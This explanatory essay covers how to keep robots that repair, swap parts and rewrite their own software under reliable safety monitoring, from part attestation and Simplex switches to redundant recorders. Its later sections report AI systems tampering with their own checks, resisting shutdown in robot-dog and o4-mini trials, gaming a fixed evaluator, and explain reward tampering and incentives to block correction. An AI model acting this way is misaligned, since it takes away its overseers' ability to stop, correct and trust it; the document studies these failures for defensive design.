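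On 8 June 2022 the agency's governing board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras, leaving about 40 that it was obliged to accept under an older agreement. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to piece together what Iran was doing. The agency later concluded that it had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made.

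Iran removed the cameras openly, so the agency knew at once and reported it publicly. But the agency had no power to put them back, and any consequences had to come from governments, which disagreed about what to do. The value of tamper evidence depends on what the people in charge can do, and are willing to do, once they know about the tampering.

A warehouse is in a much better position than the agency because it can switch its robot off. It could even automate this by having the safety controller keep the motors from running if the recorder's seal sensor detects an opening. The greater danger may be that a manager is reluctant to stop the robot. If a seal breaks during the busiest week of the year, the manager may keep the robot working and investigate later, unless somebody has decided beforehand that it must stop.

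### How a machine checks a new part

The agency can keep its cameras out of a plant operator's reach, but the warehouse robot has to handle some of its own monitors when it replaces its head camera or a joint module. ISO lists substitution among the main kinds of attack on a secure device, and a seal on the old part does not protect against it. The rest of the machine needs a way to check whether the new part is genuine.

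Computer makers have the same problem with the graphics cards and storage drives inside their servers. Many of these contain their own processors and firmware, and an altered card or drive could harm the whole machine. DMTF, an industry standards body, therefore publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for one component to check another. There appears to be no public account of a robot maker using SPDM for joints or cameras, but it could work much as it does in a server.

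Suppose the robot has just fitted a new elbow joint. The safety controller keeps the joint's motor switched off and begins the check. The two components first agree on a version of the standard and on which signature and hash methods to use. The check then has five steps:

1. **Identity.** The joint sends its public key in a certificate signed by its maker, along with any further certificates that link the maker to an authority the robot trusts. The safety controller already stores that authority's key, so it can verify the whole chain.
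2. **Challenge.** The safety controller sends the joint a new random number.
3. **Signed reply.** The joint signs this number together with a record of the exchange so far. The safety controller checks the signature with the public key from the first step.
4. **Firmware report.** The safety controller asks what firmware and settings the joint has. The joint replies with a signed list of hashes, and the safety controller compares them with the versions that people have approved.
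5. **Acceptance or isolation.** If everything matches, the safety controller lets the motor run and begins to use the joint's sensors. Otherwise it keeps the motor off, ignores the sensors and alerts a person.

The signed reply in the third step can be written as

reply = Sign(k, H(exchange so far ‖ random number))

where k is the joint's secret key and H is a hash. Anyone can copy a certificate, but a counterfeit joint without k can't produce the reply. Signing the whole exchange also exposes anyone who altered the opening messages to make the two components choose a weaker method.

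The fourth step, like measured boot, is only as reliable as the code that measures the firmware. DICE keys are one remedy. The latest edition of ISO/IEC 19790 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines attestation broadly enough to include physical characteristics, and its attestation records can contain settings and fuse values as well as hashes.

SPDM leaves the fifth step to the machine's designers, who have to decide what counts as a failure, what happens after one, and which component does the checking. If the main computer checked the joint and passed on the result, the safety controller would be relying on the computer it is meant to limit. The safety controller should do the check itself, using a list of approved firmware that the main computer can't change. It should repeat the check whenever a part loses power or its connection, because the robot might have swapped the part in the meantime.

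A successful check identifies the chip that holds the key, but does not show whether the gears or lens work or whether the robot has fitted the part correctly. A genuine camera that points at the ceiling or a genuine joint with a worn bearing can still pass. A part retired because of a fault also still has a valid certificate, unless the maker or the warehouse has put it on a list of rejected parts.

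The machine therefore has to test the part as well. The robot could turn its new camera towards a printed pattern on the warehouse wall, and the safety controller could check that the pattern appears in the right place and at the right size. It could also move the new elbow slowly through a known angle and compare the joint's reading with that of a separate sensor. These tests catch fitting mistakes, which may well be more common than counterfeit parts.

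### The objection from independent repair

Manufacturers already use electronic checks on replacement parts, a practice known as part pairing that many repairers resent. The machine stores the identity of its original parts and rejects a new one, or disables some functions, until the manufacturer approves the change. Critics argue that this lets manufacturers block used parts, exclude independent workshops and charge what they like for repairs. Owners may then have to throw away machines they could have fixed.

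Apple's phones are the best-known example. When the iPhone 13 came out in 2021, independent repairers found that replacing its screen could disable Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising its owner. Apple said it would change this. In 2023 iFixit, which sells parts and publishes repair guides, cut its repairability score for the iPhone 14 from seven out of ten to four because of part pairing, although the phone's physical design had not changed.

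After an independent workshop in Poland serviced several trains made by the company Newag, the trains would not start. The workshop hired security researchers, who reported in 2023 that the trains' software contained conditions for disabling them. Some of these depended on a train having spent time at a competitor's workshop, and in at least one case the software reacted to a component with a new serial number. Newag denied putting such conditions in the software. If the researchers are right, a check on parts served to keep a competitor out and had nothing to do with safety.

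Manufacturers reply that pairing protects customers from counterfeit parts, makes stolen machines less valuable and prevents dangerous repairs. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, examined such arguments in a 2021 report and found little evidence for them. The report dealt mainly with products that people repair, such as phones and cars. The case for pairing is stronger when a robot fits its own camera, because no technician is there to notice a wrong part.

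Still, it justifies only a check on the part. Somebody other than the robot has to approve the new camera, but that need not be the manufacturer. SPDM allows this, because a component can store up to eight certificate chains and the machine's owner can add one. A warehouse operator could test a used or independently made camera, install its own certificate and configure the safety controller to accept it. As with software updates, the robot must not have access to the signing key.

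Designers can also limit strict checks to the parts that affect a monitor. The robot could accept any gripper pad or battery cover, and fit an unfamiliar gripper motor as long as it logged the change. Apple moved some way in this direction in 2024, when it announced that customers and repairers could fit genuine used parts in recent iPhones and have them work normally, though it also began to restrict parts from phones that their owners had reported lost or stolen.

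To save money, a warehouse owner with this authority might approve a camera that detects people poorly, and the robot's maker can reasonably object to taking the blame for an accident involving a part it never tested. Laws on repair and safety partly determine how the two divide that responsibility. A signed record of who approved each part would at least let an investigator find out which of them approved the camera. An owner with its own approval key could keep its robots in working order after their maker went out of business.

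## Robots that change their own software

A safety controller can check a new joint's firmware because people have already approved a version to compare it with. If a robot writes its own software, nobody has approved the result in advance. People could inspect and sign every new version, but the robot would have to wait each time. The alternative is to let the robot rewrite most of its software freely and rely on a small fixed part that limits what any version can do.

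### The self-adaptive loop

In October 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, configure and maintain. It proposed systems that would manage themselves, with administrators setting only the goals. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described how this could work. Each managed part, such as a database or a printer, has a manager that repeats four steps:

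1. **Monitor:** collect measurements from the part and its surroundings.
2. **Analyse:** work out whether anything needs to change.
3. **Plan:** choose a change.
4. **Execute:** make the change.

All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, which may include past faults and what fixed them. Engineers call the loop MAPE-K, for monitor, analyze, plan, execute and knowledge. If the warehouse robot began dropping boxes, for example, its software could record the slips, infer that the gripper pads had worn smooth, choose a firmer grip and start using it.

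The first step in the loop collects measurements for the system's next decision rather than for the robot's overseers, and people may never see them. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess wrote that the parts of such a system would check that they were "meeting their own objectives". The loop might even take fewer measurements to save processing time, which would be reasonable for the robot but bad for an inspector who needed the data.

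Kephart and Chess also expected that the manager and the part it manages might eventually merge. The two have already merged in some cheap robots. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a vehicle that runs the whole loop inside its ordinary control cycle, because a separate manager would add too much delay on its low-cost hardware.

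*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the loop called MAPLE-K, which adds a "Legitimate" phase to verify that a plan is safe before the robot carries it out. This check protects people only if the loop can't rewrite it. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), the European project RoboSAPIENS is developing MAPLE-K and has four robots to study.

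### Robots that write their own controllers

*Weights or Skills?* (2026) compares 30 systems that write robot programs. Many of the early ones, from 2023, wrote a program once and did not improve it. The most advanced systems use feedback from failures, remember what worked and search among alternatives.

In *ENPIRE* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues gave this work to coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct code, on eight two-armed robot stations. The agents first wrote software to limit the robots' movements, judge whether an attempt had succeeded and reset the scene, and they refined it in response to human feedback. After that, the agents could rewrite the code that trained the robots, but they could no longer change this first set of software, only use it. If a robot went outside its movement limits, the attempt failed immediately.

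The agents succeeded 99% of the time at tasks such as putting pins into holes and cutting a zip tie, with several tries allowed in each attempt. Using eight robots instead of one reduced the time to learn the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. People would struggle to review every version at that speed.

Several later projects also keep something fixed. *RESET* (2026) has an agent revise a robot's control program in simulation and then runs the same program on the real robot. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) lets an agent write the next piece of control code after seeing what the last one did. *RoboACE* (2026) revises the software around an existing AI controller. In the longest run, reported in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), agents rewrote a simulated kitchen robot's software for 123 rounds over several weeks.

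| Project | What the agents can rewrite | What they cannot rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Training code and control programs | Movement limits, the success test and the reset procedure |
| RESET | The control program | The program that scores it |
| EmbodiedEvo | The next piece of control code | Protocol files and records of earlier runs |
| RoboACE | Software around the AI controller | The AI controller |
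| Wang's kitchen robot | Task programs, skills and added perception models | Evaluators, tests, the agents' memory system and the description of the robot's actuators |

A fixed evaluator can still be wrong. For much of Wang's experiment, the evaluator counted a position as within reach if it was inside a sphere around the arm's base. The agents' software learned to park the robot so that its target was on the sphere's surface, but the arm couldn't reach that far. Wang does not consider this deliberate cheating, because the agents met the evaluator's criterion. People made 113 repairs to the evaluators and other fixed parts, about two for every change to the robot's skills that passed the tests. The robot never completed its main task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge.

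Wang therefore recommends letting such systems improve their own evaluators, with a separate test for each change. This could work for an evaluator that identifies the top shelf, but applying it to a safety controller's limits would let the robot alter its own monitor. The agents could still help people find mistakes, since they often identified real faults in the evaluators when explaining why they had declined to change a skill.

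### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published a method for safely using software that nobody can verify. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, while the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but can't add, delete or alter any. A simple checker then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

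A robot's motor commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks where the command would lead. An untrusted controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, trusted controller as backup. A switch hands control to the trusted controller before the machine leaves the safe region, the set of conditions from which the trusted controller can still recover.

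Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses methods from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Engineers have to verify that the untrusted software can't corrupt the trusted controller or the switch, that both run on time, and that both still work under the faults the designers planned for. The first requirement is the tamper-proofing that a reference monitor needs, which must also prevent physical tampering by the robot's own hands.

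Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a small rover driving along a corridor. A neural network steered the rover using distances from a laser scanner. The trusted controller and the switch ran on the same chip as the network, but a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, kept them separate from it. Only the trusted part could send commands to the motors, and it had no internet connection.

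As the rover approached an obstacle, the trusted controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. In another test, a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, but the rover still finished the course without a collision.

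The rover's side margins were less secure. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. They considered this acceptable partly because the network's speed commands normally couldn't exceed 1 metre per second. But that limit was part of the untrusted network. A robot that can rewrite its own controller can remove such a limit, so the safe region must not depend on it.

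### A braking example

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards a shelf at its top speed, v, of 2 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by a = 2 metres per second every second, and there is a delay, t, of up to 0.1 seconds before they act. The distance it needs is:

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres

The switch must therefore act when the robot is at least 1.2 metres from the shelf. The delay has to include the wait for the next distance measurement as well as the time needed to process it. Other speeds, brakes and delays give different distances:

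| Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Delay (s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.20 |

The calculation doesn't depend on how the main computer chooses the robot's movements, so 1.2 metres would still be enough however often the robot rewrote its planning software. The switch would also catch honest mistakes. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a team using the AI model Claude to program a robot dog told it to walk at 1 metre per second for five seconds, although another team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

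However, physical maintenance can invalidate the calculation. If a heavier load or a badly fitted wheel halves the robot's deceleration, it needs 2.2 metres to stop. With the switch still set to 1.2 metres, the robot would hit the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second. The safety controller should therefore run a braking test after any repair that could affect stopping.

The example also assumes that the robot can't exceed 2 metres per second and that the obstacle stays still. If the untrusted software could accelerate the robot by 2 metres per second every second during the delay, the distance would rise to 1.42 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover another 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds the robot normally takes to stop.

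Larger margins make the robot safer but less useful. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the untrusted controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers can establish the safe region. If engineers could prove only that the warehouse robot stops within three metres, it would brake unnecessarily in many aisles. Jäger and colleagues address this by calculating the safe region for current conditions while the robot runs, and by switching between several trusted controllers.

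### Can anyone verify every change in advance?

It would be better still to have a program that could examine each software change beforehand and determine whether the robot would stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no program can do this for every possible system. The argument has five premises:

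1. Safety depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs are safe while others are not.
2. The system can run any program that a computer could run, with unlimited memory and time.
3. A computable rule turns each program into its successor. If two programs behave identically, so do their successors.
4. The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
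5. The checker must give a correct answer for every program in a finite time.

Therefore, no checker can determine, for every program, whether the next change will turn it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever finish. Suppose the checker exists, and let Q be a safe robot program that the next change will make unsafe. To find out whether a program M finishes, we write a robot program that first runs M and then behaves like Q. If M finishes, the combined program is safe now but will become unsafe. If M never finishes, the combined program never does anything, so it counts as unsafe both before and after the change. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

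Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe. This doesn't follow from the five premises alone. In the paper's example of a suitable rule, every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicted this would be correct for every safe program. The conclusion holds for some other rules, such as one that makes a robot start using a part of its program that has never run before.

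Real robots have limited memory, so they don't satisfy the second premise. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could in principle verify any single finite system, but points out that this might take too long to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. To check everything a general system might do, the supervisor would have to be just as general, and its own changes would be just as hard to verify.

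The theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't show that any particular change is impossible to verify.

### Verifying a smaller set of changes

Designers can avoid the theorem by dropping some of its assumptions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it may not apply if a robot can make only a small, fixed set of changes. If the warehouse robot can choose only from 20 grips and ten speed settings, for instance, engineers can test all 200 combinations, but the robot can't invent a better grip.

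A checker can also reject any change it can't verify, in which case the robot keeps its old software. This gives up the fifth premise, because the checker no longer has to give a correct answer about every program. The checker could require the robot to supply a mathematical proof with each change, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The robot would miss some safe improvements whose proofs are too long or too hard to find.

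Simplex offers more freedom because engineers verify only the trusted controller, the switch and the conditions they rely on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach for robots that use large AI models. It proposes putting clear boundaries around the model and reserving formal proof for parts whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. The paper is a research agenda, so it supports the approach with arguments rather than a working robot.

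This answers the theorem well for dangers that engineers can express as speeds, forces or distances, but less well when safety depends on context. Researchers quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) point out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm might move the same way both times. The researchers recommend clearer rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages and training that includes information about safety.

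A switch that measures only the distance to obstacles can't detect that the robot has stacked a box where it may fall on someone. If a new version of the software behaves badly in a way the switch can't detect, people need to find out from other evidence, and may then need a forced reset to restore an older version.

### Why software may gain by altering its score

A robot that improves its software by trying to raise a score may be able to raise it by interfering with how the score is calculated. Researchers call this reward tampering. In a 2019 mathematical analysis, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues distinguished changing the scoring rule from changing the information the rule uses.

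Suppose the warehouse robot gets one point for each box it moves and can move 100 boxes in a shift. It could instead spend the time it takes to move ten boxes on altering the scoring program, so that each later box earned ten points.

| Plan | Boxes moved | Recorded score | Score under the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move boxes for the whole shift | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alter the scoring first | 90 | 900 | 90 |

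Software that chooses the plan with the highest recorded score will alter the scoring. Let sₜ be the state of the warehouse at time t, and Rₜ the scoring rule in force at that time. The software is maximising the sum of

Rₜ(sₜ)

over the shift, and it can increase this sum by changing Rₜ. Designers can remove the incentive by having the software judge every future state by the rule in force when it makes the plan, R₀:

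R₀(sₜ)

Altering the scoring program then only wastes time, because 90 is less than 100.

This solution depends on the software comparing plans in this way. A neural network trained by trial and error may not, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the network happens to raise its score by altering the scoring program, training will make it more likely to do so again. The network must therefore be unable to alter the scoring program during training as well, which is a good reason to use a read-only scorer like the one in *RESET*.

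Judging the future by today's rule can also give the software an incentive to resist correction. If people plan to start rewarding careful handling instead of speed, the robot could score better under today's rule by preventing the change, because it would move more boxes. Everitt and colleagues propose having the software plan as if its future versions would keep following today's rule, whatever changes people made. The software then gains nothing by blocking the change, but it also gains nothing by protecting the scoring program from damage, so people have to protect that program.

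A fixed rule doesn't remove the software's incentive to change the information the rule receives, for example by covering the camera that detects people. Designers can remove that incentive by basing the software's score on its best estimate of where people are, since covering the camera doesn't move anyone. This works only if the estimate is accurate and the software can't raise its score by making the estimate worse.

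These assumptions are hard to check in a large neural network. Designers can try to remove the incentive, but in case that fails, they should also make sure the robot can't reach the scoring program or the monitors.

### AI systems that altered their own checks

In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI coding system that rewrites its own code, interfered with a check that its developers used to detect false reports. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that an AI model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

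Ten physical trials are enough to show that the behaviour can occur on a real robot, but too few to estimate how often it does. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Unclear instructions may explain much of why models interfere with being shut down. People who tell a model both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may not make clear which matters more. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small project that tested this explanation on o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. The model had to solve arithmetic problems on a computer that was about to shut down. It interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, although its instructions were to allow it. When the instructions made shutdown the highest priority, the model complied in all 100 runs. The project repeated an analysis by Google DeepMind researchers, who had concluded that ambiguous instructions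 explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did.

The evidence from the robot dog is less clear. Palisade Research found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. The two results may not conflict, because the models, tasks and instructions differed. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, which is too high for an emergency stop. People should give a robot clear instructions about shutdown, but its stop circuit should work even if the software doesn't follow them.

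## Repairing and updating the monitor itself

A stop circuit that works today also has to work after years of use. Relays wear out, backup batteries lose capacity, and engineers sometimes find a flaw in a safety controller's firmware long after they installed it. Somebody has to deal with these problems, and in a robot that did all its own maintenance, it would be the robot. The difficulty takes the form of a short argument:

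1. Monitors wear out and need updates.
2. Whoever repairs or updates a part must have access to it.
3. A fully self-maintaining robot repairs and updates all its parts.
4. Therefore, a fully self-maintaining robot must have access to its monitor.

If the premises hold, a robot either has access to its monitor or is not fully self-maintaining. But each premise allows some leeway. Engineers who design machines for remote places already use or plan five arrangements that take advantage of this leeway, mostly for reliability.

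*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives the most detailed costs. It is a design study of how robots could maintain a one-megawatt data centre in orbit that needed about 400 routine replacements a year. Its figures are planning assumptions rather than measurements, and most cover maintenance in general, not just monitors.

### Monitors that outlast the service interval

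Monitors wear out, but a robot with spare recorders can probably stay monitored until a person next visits, without ever needing to touch the recorders itself. Suppose a recorder has a 5% chance of failing in a year and a technician comes once a year. In a fleet of 1,000 robots with one recorder each, about 50 will lose their recorder before the visit. With two recorders in each robot, only two or three robots a year will lose both. With three, only about one robot in the whole fleet will lose all its recorders every eight years.

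These figures assume that the recorders fail independently. Sikka and colleagues point out that redundancy adds mass and cost to a spacecraft and still leaves it vulnerable to unanticipated and cascading faults. Duplicates also don't help with updates, because all three copies will share any flaw in the recorder's firmware. Redundancy therefore postpones repairs, which may be enough for a robot in a warehouse but not for one that nobody will ever visit.

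### Sealed units that the robot can swap

A robot can carry a part without opening it or changing its software, but the premise about access treats all three as the same thing. The Canadian Space Agency (2011) announced that the robot Dextre had replaced a faulty circuit-breaker box on the International Space Station, a job that spacewalking astronauts had done until then. Dextre restored part of the station's backup power by swapping the whole box, so it didn't have to repair anything inside.

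The warehouse robot could replace its recorder in the same way if it had two recorder sockets. It would plug in a sealed new recorder, wait for the outside server to check the new recorder's key, let both recorders run for a few minutes, and only then unplug the old one. The server would need a full copy of the old log beforehand, because the robot might drop or crush the old recorder while carrying it to the people who collect it.

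Swapping the safety controller is harder. If the stop circuit lets the motors run only while the controller permits it, the robot's arms will stop as soon as they unplug the controller, and the robot won't be able to fit the new one. A bypass could keep the arms moving, but the robot could also use it to work without a safety controller. The robot needs either a second safety controller that can take over completely or outside help.

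Sealed units also need connectors, latches and a stock of spares. In Turyshev's middle estimate, maintenance hardware and spare parts make up about 12% of the data centre's mass. Turyshev recommends keeping a history of each spare and using its weight, outline, electrical self-test and independent cameras to confirm its identity and location. A spare recorder that spends six months on a shelf within the robots' reach needs at least as much care.

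### A second robot or a person

Another option is to accept that the robot won't do all its own repairs. In Turyshev's design, mobile robots bring parts to fixed arms, and the fixed arms can repair the mobile robots. If that fails, the data centre uses a spare robot. A visiting spacecraft can replace all the local robots, and people come only as a last resort.

This arrangement needs more robots than the work alone would justify. The routine jobs would take up no more than a fifth of one robot's available hours each year, but the data centre needs at least three or four robots so that one breakdown doesn't end all maintenance. The robots also need about one major repair a year, which takes 8 to 20 hours. Turyshev notes that no space mission has yet demonstrated repairing a disabled maintenance robot. Dextre's camera replacement came close, but the arm it worked on was still usable.

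People are more adaptable and, in some places, far more expensive. Turyshev gives an illustrative cost of $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a year for a permanent crew in orbit. Even for contaminated nuclear sites, Shi proposes robots that people can rearrange by hand if they get the chance. In a warehouse, sending a technician is probably the cheapest solution.

A second robot helps with oversight only if someone else controls it. If the same fleet server controls both robots, an intruder on that server can use one to alter the other's recorder. The manufacturer or an inspection company could instead provide a service robot with its own keys and log. That robot would need access to every monitor in the building, so anyone who took it over could do more damage than with an ordinary robot.

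### Updates that somebody else signs

Access and authority are easier to separate in software, because a robot can install a signed update without being able to sign one. The robot's operator should not be the only signer. A warehouse manager under pressure to move more boxes has a reason to approve firmware that stops the robots less often, and anyone who broke into the manager's systems could approve it too.

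Turyshev recommends separating update-signing authorities geographically and organisationally, and requiring two people or two authorities to approve a firmware change for the whole data centre. Each update should go to a small, non-critical part of the system first. Suppose 2% of updates to the safety controller have a serious hidden defect. If the manufacturer sends each update to all 1,000 robots at once, an average of 20 robots per update receive a defective one. If it first tries each update on ten robots and catches any defect there, the average falls to 0.2. Testing this way delays the full release, which matters most when the update fixes a flaw that intruders are already using.

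Voyager 1 shows how much engineers can repair remotely. On 14 November 2023, the spacecraft stopped sending readable data about its own condition. According to NASA (2024), it was still receiving commands and otherwise operating normally, but a memory chip had failed in the computer that packages its data for transmission. About 3% of that computer's memory was corrupted, including some of its software.

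Engineers couldn't repair the chip, so they decided to move the affected software elsewhere in memory. No free space was large enough for all of it, so they divided it into sections, adjusted these to work together and corrected every reference to the old locations. On 18 April 2024 they sent the section that handles data about the spacecraft's condition. A signal takes 22 and a half hours each way, and on 20 April they read that data for the first time in five months.

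People had repaired a monitor in a machine they could never visit, and the machine had no control over the change. But for five months nobody could check Voyager 1's condition, and the repair was possible only because the route for incoming commands still worked. Turyshev proposes protecting such a route with a slow command link that doesn't depend on the main network and a recovery copy of the software that nothing can alter. Even then, a software update can't replace a worn relay or a cracked lens.

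### Stopping when the monitor fails

The robot can also leave a broken monitor alone and stop until someone else repairs it. To stop safely, it needs a plan that doesn't depend on the failed part. *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (Althoff, Giusti and colleagues) describes an arm that always has such a plan ready. Before each short step, the arm's software checks that taking the step and then stopping completely would avoid every position a nearby person could reach in that time. If it can't confirm this, the arm carries out the stop it confirmed one step earlier. This stop is the default, so it still happens if the computer that plans new movements breaks down.

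The working time lost to a monitor failure depends on how long the robot waits for a repair. If the monitor in each warehouse robot fails once a year and a technician takes eight hours to fix it, the fleet loses about 0.1% of its time. In orbit, the wait for a replacement from Earth could be 180 days. Turyshev calculates that if an accident disables a tenth of an orbital data centre once every five years, that wait reduces the centre's average capacity by about 1%. A spare unit that starts within a day reduces the loss to about 0.005%. This is a reason to keep a spare monitor, or a spare robot, close to any robot that has to stop when its monitor fails.

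False alarms add to the waiting time. A data centre that tests 100,000 sensor channels once a second makes 8.64 billion tests a day. To keep random false alarms to one every ten days, only about one test in 86 billion can give a false alarm. Turyshev warns that thresholds this strict can make slowly developing faults hard to detect, and recommends combining evidence from several measurements and using fast, simple limits for immediate dangers.

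Stopping prevents an unmonitored robot from doing harm, but a technician still has to come and repair the monitor. Stopping is therefore no use to a machine like Voyager 1, which no technician can reach.

The argument therefore holds in its strict form, because a robot that did every job on its monitor, including deciding which parts and updates to accept, could alter the monitor. But the robot can do much of the physical work while someone else makes those decisions, and that is all the self-maintenance most owners are likely to need.

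### When maintenance makes an intact monitor wrong

A robot can also make a monitor wrong without touching it. Suppose the warehouse robot's safety controller limits the shoulder joint to 1 radian a second, or about 57 degrees. The speed of the arm's tip is the joint's speed multiplied by the arm's length:

v = ωL

If the safety controller limits the arm's rotation to 1 radian per second, the tip of a 0.8 m arm moves at no more than 0.8 metres per second. If the robot then replaces the arm with a 1.2 m one, the tip can move at 1.2 metres per second, even though the controller still has its original firmware and an intact seal and enforces the same limit.

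The speed isn't the only thing that changes. If both arms are straight, uniform and equally thick, the longer one has 1.5 times the mass and about 3.4 times the resistance to being stopped. Suppose the joint's brake stops the old arm in a tenth of a second. Ignoring gravity, the same brake gives these results:

| Arm | Joint limit (rad/s) | Greatest tip speed (m/s) | Distance the tip travels while stopping |
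|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1 | 0.8 | 4 cm |
| 1.2 m | 1 | 1.2 | 20 cm |
| 1.2 m, with a corrected limit | 0.67 | 0.8 | 9 cm |

Lowering the joint limit to 0.67 radians per second restores the old tip speed, but the arm still needs more than twice the old distance to stop. It also reaches 40 cm farther, so a distance that was safe for people before may no longer be.

Industrial safety controllers can limit the tip's speed directly. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), a manual for the company's robots, lists joint-speed supervision and tool-speed supervision as separate functions. Tool-speed supervision would solve the problem if the controller had the right dimensions. With the old length, it would calculate a speed of 0.8 metres per second when the tip was moving at 1.2.

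Someone or something therefore has to tell the safety controller about the new arm. If the main computer does this, it can falsely report a short arm so that the robot can move faster. A person can do it instead. ABB's manual has separate steps for granting users safety permissions, configuring tools and validating the result, and a section on changes to the robot or its surroundings. This keeps the decision with people, but the robot may have to wait for them after every unusual repair.

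The arm could also supply its own dimensions. In the system that Althoff and colleagues built, each module stores a description of itself, and a central control unit combines these into a model of the whole robot. The software uses this model both to move the arm and to check that its movements are safe. In their experiments, control performance stayed the same after people reassembled the robots. But if a module's description gave the wrong length, the software's safety proof would be valid for a robot with those dimensions and might not apply to the real one.

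The arm's maker could sign the description, and the safety controller could check it along with the arm's firmware. But a signature can't show that the arm is bent or that the robot has added something to it. The PR2 that screwed hooks onto itself, for example, changed its shape with parts that had no description.

### Measuring the new body

The safety controller can check some of this itself. If the shoulder turns a straight arm through 60 degrees, the tip's start and end positions are one arm's length apart. A wall camera connected to the safety controller would measure 0.8 m for the old arm and 1.2 m for the new one, whatever the main computer reported.

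Measuring the motor's effort is less reliable. A uniform 0.8 m arm weighing 6 kg and a uniform 1.2 m arm weighing 4 kg each need about 23.5 newton-metres of torque to hold them out horizontally, so a controller that measured only torque couldn't distinguish them.

A short test can also miss faults that appear only in other conditions. Bray and Cheng (2026), in *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?*, studied simulated robots made of wheeled modules that join and separate, and wanted to predict from a 12-second test drive how well each new combination would move. In one example, a wheel received half its normal voltage. A six-module body still achieved 99.6% of the commanded motion because the healthy wheels pulled the weak one along, but the faulty module achieved only 87.1% on its own.

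In another example, extrapolating beyond the test data would have misled the robot. The test drive ran one wheel at up to 67% of its top unloaded speed, but a planned diagonal movement required 86%. A standard model of the motor, fitted to the test data, predicted that the wheel could reach 92%. The wheel's actual limit was 77%, so the robot would have approved a movement it couldn't make.

Bray and Cheng add a safety margin to their predictions. In 0.95% of their simulated test episodes, the method approved a body for a job it couldn't do, against a limit of 10%. That error rate is good for choosing which robot to send on a job, but it would be high for a limit that protects people. A speed limit would also need an estimate of the most a body can do, and this method estimates the least.

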